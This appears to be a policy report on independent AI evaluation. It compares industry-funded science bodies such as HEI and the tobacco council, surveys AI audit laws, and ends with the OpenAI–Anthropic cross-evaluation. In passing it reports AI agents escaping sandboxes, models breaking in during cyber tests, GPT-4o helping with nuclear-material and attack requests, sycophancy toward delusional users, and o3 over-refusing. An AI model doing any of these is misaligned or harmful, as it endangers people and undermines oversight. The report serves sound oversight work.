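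The right to data access has been slow to produce research. The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025, and regulators began assessing applications after the rules took effect on 29 October, as the European Board for Digital Services (2025) announced. They were still assessing the first wave in February 2026, according to Brandstätter's *EU's platform data-access system enters crucial test phase* (2026). In March, Goanta and Iamnitchi described their own failed application and offered advice to others in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). On 19 May, almost seven months after the system opened, the Commission and several regulators met the platforms to help get the first data requests started, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

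## Research paid for or staffed by industry: car exhaust, the ozone layer and tobacco

Meta paid for the 2020 election study and decided which data the academics could hold. American carmakers accepted much less control over research into their own products when they and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980. Companies that used ozone-destroying chemicals sent engineers to the panels that advised governments on replacing those chemicals. Cigarette companies created a research body that helped them dispute for decades that smoking causes cancer.

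### How the Health Effects Institute keeps funders away from findings

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test how their exhaust affects health. The companies and EPA distrusted each other, and each produced research to defend its own position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Daniel Greenbaum, then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), calls the result "dueling, defensive science". He says the head of EPA and the companies' chief executives wanted a source of research that both sides could trust.

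The EPA and the vehicle industry normally each pay half of HEI's core budget. If either paid for everything, the other could dismiss the results as biased. In 2000 the industry's half came from 28 manufacturers, so each paid less than 2% of the total on average and could do little damage by leaving.

Greenbaum (2012), in *Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum*, and his later slides describe the rules that separate this money from the science:

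- EPA and the industry must both accept the members of HEI's board, but no current employee of a sponsor can join it.
- The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee without asking the sponsors to approve the members.
- Sponsors suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plan. The research committee then runs an open competition and picks the studies.
- Scientists must report every analysis they did, including those that found no effect. The review committee can demand the underlying data, and it publishes a commentary with each report.
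- HEI takes no position on policy, because its board fears that people would read later results as a defence of that position.

HEI checks scientists for real and current conflicts of interest, but does not exclude them just because they have worked for industry, EPA or an environmental group. Greenbaum argues that a ban would lose some of the best experts. Sponsors still influence the agenda, which is a weakness of the system. If neither EPA nor the carmakers want to know something, it may never get into the five-year plan.

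Even so, the rules are stricter than those of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, where a representative of an industry funder sat on the board that authorised publication.

### Why industry doubted the air-pollution studies

HEI's best-known project concerned two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities study (1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after the researchers adjusted for smoking and other risks. The American Cancer Society study (1995) followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted than in the least polluted.

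Both studies linked pollution to more deaths, but they differed on the size of the effect. The gap in pollution between the dirtiest and cleanest cities was 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre in the Harvard study and 24.5 in the Cancer Society's. If risk rises by a constant proportion, each extra 10 micrograms went with about 13% more deaths in the Harvard study and about 7% more in the Cancer Society's.

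In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles. It claimed the limits would prevent 15,000 premature deaths a year, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*. Inside Climate News reports that groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries led an effort to discredit the research.

Some of the objections were reasonable. People in dirty cities might smoke more or exercise less, and the studies might not have fully adjusted for this. The pollution measurements covered one to nine years, too few to describe anyone's lifetime exposure. Outsiders could not check the data, because the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

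Opponents also argued that the effect was small and expensive to act on. Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, calls the associations weak and puts the cost of the standards at $70 billion a year or more, compared with EPA's estimate of $6.3 billion for partial compliance. A small association needs more careful checking because a modest difference in lifestyle might explain a 17% increase in deaths, whereas no plausible difference could explain why smokers get lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of non-smokers. But a small effect can still kill many people. In a city of a million where 1% of residents die each year, a 17% increase would mean 1,700 more deaths every year.

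### Opening the data to outsiders

In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked HEI to reanalyse the Six Cities study and offered it the original data. The American Cancer Society later made the same offer. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes what happened next:

1. HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone affiliated with the original studies, but not everyone who had expressed an opinion on them. At least two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of research.
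2. An advisory board commented on the plan. Its members came from General Motors, Mobil, EPA, the car workers' union and the American Lung Association, among others.
3. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, after checking the leading candidates for ties to the original researchers and to campaigns over the standard.
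4. In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team would keep them in a secure computing facility, reveal nothing about individuals, and return or dispose of all copies at the end. It could publish all its methods and results.
5. The original researchers answered questions but did none of the new analysis. They could publish comments alongside the results.
6. A separate panel reviewed the finished work.

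Auditors compared 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the computer files. They found mistakes, including programming errors that had left 5,421 deaths of women out of the Cancer Society's analysis, which should have counted 56,558 deaths. Some records no longer existed. The auditors could not check the Cancer Society study's pollution measurements, so Krewski's team built a new set from government databases.

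None of this changed the main results much. Using the original methods, the team calculated that deaths were 28% higher in the most polluted of the six cities, where the published figure was 26%. For the Cancer Society study, it calculated 18%, where the published figure was 17%. The team then tried many other models, but adding information on exercise, lung function and marital status made little difference, as did using the new pollution data.

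Other tests weakened the association without eliminating it. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution levels and death rates, and the link with fine particles shrank when the team allowed for this. It also shrank when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. If sulfur dioxide caused some of the deaths, cutting particles would save fewer lives than EPA expected.

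A reanalysis can catch errors and test assumptions, but it can't show that the same pattern would appear in other people. Dozens of later studies found the pattern in different populations. In its *HEI Oral Comments*, the Health Effects Institute recommends opening original data only in a limited number of cases, where no comparable studies exist.

The result is good evidence of HEI's independence, since it supported a regulation that many companies opposed. It would be stronger evidence if the carmakers, who paid half of HEI's budget, had had the most to lose, but much of the cost of cutting fine particles was going to fall on coal-burning power stations.

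### What the reanalysis did for policy

Lawsuits delayed the 1997 standard until a Supreme Court decision in 2001. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Ongoing Clean Air Debate*, written by opponents of the rule, predicted that the decision would let EPA go ahead. HEI's work removed the argument that nobody independent had checked the science, but it did not decide the case, because the justices ruled on EPA's legal powers, including whether it had to weigh costs.

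HEI continued to support research using the Cancer Society's data. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports an extended analysis suggesting that the risk of death from heart disease was much higher than researchers had thought. EPA lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

The reanalysis did not satisfy everyone who had demanded the data. In January 2021 EPA completed a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose raw data were not public, including the two that HEI had reanalyzed, but a court threw it out within weeks. Opponents could keep objecting that the data were confidential because most people had to rely on HEI's account of what was in the files.

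### Money in 2025 and 2026

HEI's funding has become less evenly balanced between its funders. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA's grants for its core air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, though some of that may have come from oil companies, which also support HEI. EPA paid another $5.1 million under contracts for research on oil and gas production, so it still supplied more than half of HEI's income. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received and ended the year with $5.9 million in net assets.

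The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have ended research grants from EPA's Office of Research and Development, one of HEI's sponsors, according to Hill Heat's *House Appropriations Committee* (2025). EPA went further and closed the office, as Environmental Health News' *Trump administration's elimination of EPA’s research office weakens chemical risk oversight* reports. HEI's funding outlook partly recovered in September 2025, when EPA's Office of Air and Radiation gave it a new $15 million grant, recorded in HigherGov's *84114801 Project Grant*.

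The grant averages $3 million a year and runs until August 2030, so it covers 2026. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports $25 million in funding for 2015 to 2020, about $5 million a year. If the industry keeps paying what it paid in 2025, it will supply well over half of the core budget. HEI's rules still keep companies away from individual studies, but equal funding was meant to stop either side from threatening the whole organisation.

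### Engineers on the ozone panels

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, foams, aerosol sprays and solvents. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century and to review the treaty at least every four years, with advice from expert panels.

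William Clark of Harvard says in the *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) that government negotiators assumed scientific information was tainted by the interests of the country that produced it. International panels gave governments a common account of the damage to the ozone layer.

Companies mattered most on the technology panel, which told governments how fast each industry could stop using the chemicals. Its committees covered sectors such as refrigeration, solvents and fire-fighting. An electronics company's engineer could tell more easily than an official whether a circuit board cleaned without CFCs would fail a year later. Engineers from several companies could also challenge a colleague who claimed that no alternative would work.

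The committee members' employers benefited too. The political scientist Edward Parson argues in his history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), that members learned about alternatives early and solved technical problems together while they assessed them. Many members worked for companies that bought CFCs rather than making them. Once those companies expected a phase-out, they needed a replacement and had little reason to defend the old chemicals. The Canadian telecommunications company Nortel, for example, spent about $1 million on giving up CFC solvents and saved about $4 million.

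The panel managed conflicts of interest without excluding the people who had them. Governments nominated the experts, who served as individuals rather than as company representatives. Committees included people from competing companies alongside officials and academics, and members disclosed their interests. In 2012 governments adopted more detailed rules on disclosure and on when members should withdraw from a discussion. Many members' employers still paid for their time, but the panel only advised governments, which made the decisions.

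In 1989 the first technology assessment found that countries could eliminate nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000. The next year governments agreed to phase them out completely by then, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

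### Did substitutes do the work?

A rival view is that the treaty succeeded because companies could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, got only about 2% of its revenue from the chemicals and was well placed to make replacements. It announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, a year before the technology panel's first report, so the panel can't have caused that decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that the United States expected to gain far more from the treaty than it would cost, so it had good reason to act in any case.

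But the threat of a treaty helped to create the substitutes that made the treaty cheap. DuPont had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it around 1986, when regulation looked likely again. DuPont's new products also did not meet every need. Electronics companies often switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether, and the technology committees helped to spread solutions like these.

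Expert panels evidently work much less well when the companies concerned expect to lose from a change. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, provides a partial test of this. The same treaty covered it, with the same kind of technical committee, but American strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute they considered as good. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991.

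Industry experts may also have influenced which substitutes were adopted. A panel full of people who sell solutions can be right that a problem is solvable and still favour the solutions they sell. Chemical companies promoted hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Greenpeace accused the industry of neglecting hydrocarbons, which are flammable but far less damaging to the climate, and helped a German manufacturer launch a hydrocarbon refrigerator in 1993. Governments did not agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

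### How tobacco grants prolonged doubt

In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in more than 400 newspapers and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

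Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity. A board of outside scientists reviewed proposals and awarded grants, mostly to university researchers. The committee and the council gave out close to $300 million over more than four decades.

Most of the grants paid for genuine science, but many went to general questions about how cancer starts or who inherits a tendency to it, whose answers could not settle whether smoking was to blame. The companies cited the research programme as proof that the question was still open, and they could do so without any scientist finding cigarettes harmless. In a survey led by the public health researcher Michael Cummings in about 1989, nearly all the council's grant holders who responded believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious and often fatal diseases.

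From the 1960s, company lawyers picked "special projects" that might help in court or before Congress, and the council paid for them without the usual review by its board of outside scientists. The council also tried to control some results. Freddy Homburger, who found cancer in hamsters exposed to smoke in the early 1970s, later testified that the council's representatives had pressed him not to use the word "cancer" and that he had lost his funding.

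Leaks and lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal documents public in the 1990s. A chemist at R.J. Reynolds had concluded in 1953, before the companies set up the committee, that the clinical evidence tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 1974 Alexander Spears of Lorillard wrote that the industry had selected its joint research to serve public relations, politics and litigation rather than specific scientific goals.

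The council closed as part of the companies' 1998 legal settlements. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main cigarette companies had conspired to deceive the public, partly through this research programme.

### Funding and bias more generally

The conclusions of individual papers also correlated with their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only ten (13%) of the other 75 did. The companies may have sought out scientists who already agreed with them, so the figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind.

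The effect is usually smaller outside tobacco. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed drug and medical device studies for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often as other studies, though their methods looked no worse on standard checks. A company can get this result without falsifying data, by testing its drug against a weak competitor or choosing the outcome on which the drug does best.

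Disclosure helps readers take such choices into account, but it can come very late. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us* describes how *The Lancet* retracted a commentary half a century after publishing it, when researchers showed that its author had been a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson.

### Design or incentives

| | Health Effects Institute | Ozone technology panel | Tobacco research bodies |
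|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | EPA and vehicle makers, normally half each | Governments and many members' employers | Cigarette companies |
| Who decided what to study | Committees without sponsors' employees, after sponsors had suggested priorities | Governments | Outside scientists, but lawyers for special projects |
| Who could hold back a bad result | Neither sponsor, under HEI's rules | No single company | The council or its lawyers, in some projects |
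| What proof of harm would cost the companies | Cleaner engines and fuels | A change of chemicals, sometimes at a profit | Much of their main business |

The design differences probably mattered. HEI had to publish its results whichever side they hurt, and the ozone panel had to answer a question from governments by a deadline. The tobacco bodies answered only to the companies and had no deadline for reaching a conclusion. Guston and colleagues suggest that organisations between science and politics stay stable by being accountable to both sides, which fits HEI and the ozone panel but not the tobacco bodies.

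But the last row of the table could explain much of the same pattern. Carmakers can pass on the cost of cleaner engines, their competitors face the same rules, and some suppliers even gain. *Science (and Engineering!) in Action*, a talk by a retired executive of the engine maker Cummins (Wall, 2023), quotes a statement that "standards drive technology and new technology enables more stringent standards". Cigarette companies, by contrast, had no safe cigarette to sell. They would probably never have agreed to HEI's rules, so the bad design of their research body partly resulted from their incentives.

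Three cases are too few to separate the effects of design and incentives, though comparisons within a case help a little. The panels on methyl bromide were designed much like those on CFCs, but the incentives were worse, and so was the phase-out. Within the tobacco council, the incentives were constant but the design varied. Grants that outside scientists reviewed produced mostly sound research, while the lawyers' projects served litigation. This suggests that good rules can protect individual studies from a hostile funder but cannot stop it from using the whole programme to delay action.

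AI developers are like the carmakers when an evaluation reveals a problem they can fix with a better filter or tighter monitoring. They would be more like the cigarette companies if an evaluation showed that they could not safely sell their most capable models at all. Rules like HEI's, including those in proposals to pool funding for AI evaluators, are most useful if developers accept them before anyone knows which kind of result an evaluation will produce.

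HEI's pace would suit AI evaluation less well. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to the published report. The agreement on data access alone took 11 months, so AI evaluators would need to sign one before a dispute began.

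## Laws that require or license outside evaluation

A law can settle what evaluators may access and publish before any dispute begins, and it can do so for every developer at once. Most outside testing of AI models has depended on invitation, but lawmakers have begun to require it. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. California will license auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Policymakers call these licensed auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs).

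| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Auditors, not developers | Six companies, by promise |
| Who counts as independent | Qualified outsiders with technical expertise | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An auditor outside the company's control whose fee does not depend on the result | Undefined |
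| What access evaluators get | "Adequate" access, which can include activations and versions with the fewest safeguards | All materials reasonably necessary | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| What gets published | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A summary and a redacted audit report | Auditors' details, but not their findings | Unspecified; reports go to a board committee |
| When it applies | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Audits from January 2028 | Designation rules due by January 2028, compulsory registration from January 2029 | Since September 2026 |
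| What happens on refusal | A developer must show compliance with EU law another way, or risk a fine or recall | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing for developers; auditors can lose their status | No penalty |

### The European duty and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. The Act does not specify who must do the evaluating. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds the requirement to use outside evaluators. The chapter's chairs, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers can comply in other ways, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta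 declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two situations in which signatories to the Code can skip outside evaluation. One is that the model is as safe as another model that has already met the Code's requirements. This exemption saves scarce evaluators from repeating their work on a minor update. But developers judge the similarity partly from benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

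The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Code gives the example of a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But a developer can help cause the shortage, because good evaluators may turn it down if it offers only a week of access and insists on approving the report.

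The Code's examples of adequate access go well beyond usual practice. They include activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside a model would alter its output. As of January 2026, five months after the rules took effect, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and order recalls, under the EU AI Act. The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

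But the Act covers models that developers put on the EU market, so the Commission probably could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The June block on foreign users of Mythos 5 also showed that a developer willing to sell in Europe and submit to European tests may not be free to do so.

### Illinois audits the company, not the model

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires an annual audit of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. These frameworks describe how developers manage catastrophic risks. California and New York already required large developers to publish them, but according to the law firm Akerman, neither state had a clear way to check that developers followed them.

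The auditor must judge whether the developer has written, published and followed its framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, explain any material deviations, and disclose its own conflicts of interest, but it does not have to test a model. Before a release, the developer must publish how much outside evaluators were involved, and it could lawfully report that none were.

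The Illinois law gives auditors unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises, limit their notes and bind them to confidentiality. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy. METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger in one respect, because it lets METR publicly dispute a redaction, a right the Illinois law doesn't give auditors.

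A bad audit does not stop a release, though it could help the attorney general prove a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports fines that are small for companies of this size. The highest fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but most of the definition depends on death, injury or damage on a huge scale. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cyber tests would probably not have qualified.

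### California licenses the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they can show expertise, independence and sound methods. An early draft, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a commission for AI standards and safety. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives its role to the existing agency and states that developers do not have to hire an IVO.

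Developers may still want to hire an outside auditor because of lawsuits. If someone claims that a model harmed them, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Connecticut's pilot programme, passed in May, offers verified companies a similar benefit. Careful developers have more reason to pay for an audit than reckless ones, because an unfavourable report might help the person suing.

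AB 1405 sets stricter rules for auditors. From January 2029, they must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not take on a client if a financial or employment tie would impair their objectivity, and they can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. Earlier drafts, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

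Running the registry will also cost money. The agency estimated $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. A developer could partly make up for the lack of licensing by hiring an independent verification organization (IVO) for its Illinois audit that is designated by California, which licenses auditors but does not require audits.

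### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

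A company could satisfy that wording by hiring a friendly consultant for a week. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is no common auditor or testing method, though the signatories will meet to develop standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's most useful feature may be the board committee, because directors who have read a warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. The signatories also accepted that turning these steps into law might make sense.

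One proposal in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still listed the bill as introduced, not passed, in October.

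The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a related discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license the IVOs. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more auditors, but it would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work.

### Who should pay

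Illinois and California both let developers pay their auditors, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This stops developers from openly paying for a favorable result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Kalkar and colleagues compare direct fees with the way banks paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds the case of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud.

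In Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, which is setting up a full-service evaluation practice, the evaluator works for the company it checks. Accenture also sells services that help businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its sales. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. It is less clear whether Illinois's ban on a "financial interest in the other party" covers a commercial partnership or only something like owning shares.

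Under a pooled levy, developers pay into a fund that chooses the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. They want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and an independent nonprofit to run it.

A voluntary fund of this kind would have few members. If six developers paid equally, each would supply 17% of the money and could seriously damage the fund by leaving, whereas the average carmaker supplied less than 2% of the Health Effects Institute's budget. Meta reduced this problem for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content decisions, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. But the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

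Kalkar and colleagues would make the levy compulsory, like the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. Neither developers nor IVOs would help govern the fund. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the payers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Even compulsory fees give the payers some influence. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the regulator negotiates its performance targets with the industry.

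Publicly funded evaluators do not depend on developers for money, but politicians can interfere with their work. White House officials, for example, told CAISI to stop publishing. Public funding also means that taxpayers pay for risks that companies create and profit from. Philanthropy avoids both problems, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also steer evaluators towards the risks that the donors personally worry about, and METR, which is funded by donations, still needed developers to give it access to their models.

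For routine audits, a compulsory levy seems the best of these options, because it takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Public funding suits classified tests better, since the government has to control who takes part in them anyway.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean that someone read a developer's documents for a week or that a team searched its systems for a year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what evaluators get to see, while these describe how far readers can trust the conclusion:

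- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole organisation. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
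- AAL-3 takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers its systems and processes more fully. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 lets auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Suppose a developer gives auditors a list of every time its agents broke out of a sandbox. At the first level, the auditors might accept the list as complete. At the second, they could compare it with raw logs and interview the staff who compiled it. At the fourth, they would need to establish that nobody had deleted any logs. Even an honest company can produce an incomplete list, as Anthropic did when its first search missed the January breach.

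Under these definitions, an Illinois audit could reach AAL-2 for a company's internal controls because the auditor sees unredacted documents, but it could still provide little assurance about the model itself. The accord does not require even AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. A developer that releases a major model every three months, for example, will release four between one annual audit and the next. They would therefore combine periodic audits, continuous automated monitoring, and reviews after each major release or serious incident.

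Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. But they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from organisations like their own.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Evaluators do not yet have reliable methods for answering many of the questions a law might require them to answer. Kalkar and colleagues, who support IVOs, acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist. They would start with requirements that evaluators can already check and add others as methods improve. An auditor could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company would gain nothing by withholding information. This approach works well for audits of conduct, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but less well for verifying that a model cannot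 help build a weapon.

There are also too few evaluators, and many of them share friends, former employers and opinions about AI risk with the developers' staff. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further, but lax rules would fill it with people who hope to be hired by the developers they audit. The field has roughly a year and a half to prepare before the 2028 start date, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The fixed date gives firms a reason to train people now, and small specialist firms could work together on one audit. But developers compete for the same experts and can usually pay more.

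If a company's safety framework commits it to little, even a competent auditor may only be able to confirm that the company did what little it promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores involve judgement, and developers have since revised some of the frameworks, but phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are hard to audit.

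A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises can encourage them to promise less. Illinois limits this by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects and making developers publish a justification for any material change, but it sets no minimum standard for most of those subjects. A better law would let auditors apply their own criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Kalkar and colleagues mainly object that most of these laws concentrate on catastrophes. Illinois, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk that a model unfairly rejects job applicants would not qualify, however many people it harmed. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to check particular uses instead, because the same model may need an audit when it screens applicants but not when it drafts emails.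 Such audits need information from both the developer and the customer. In Michigan, state auditors struggled to get credible data about an unemployment agency's algorithm because the agency depended on an outside supplier for it.

Because there are so few evaluators, it makes sense for them to start with harms that can't be reversed, such as a pandemic. People who suffer everyday harms can often complain, sue or go to an existing regulator, although this argument is weaker for people who never learn that a model rejected them. Connecticut's pilot will test the broader approach, with up to five IVOs checking AI systems against risks that the state defines.

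## Evaluation between competitors and between China and the United States

Independent auditors are scarce, but rival developers employ people who know how to test frontier models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. American and Chinese institutions also test models from the other country, usually without the developer's help.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

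In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company used the other's API, the interface through which outside programmers use a model, and each relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

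*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 that played the user and made up the surroundings, starting from 250 short scenarios. Each model's scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model graded the transcripts, in most cases without being told which model had produced them.

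GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. They gave advice on buying nuclear materials on the dark web and on attacking sporting events, and a direct request was usually enough. The o3 model resisted misuse about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 was prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional.

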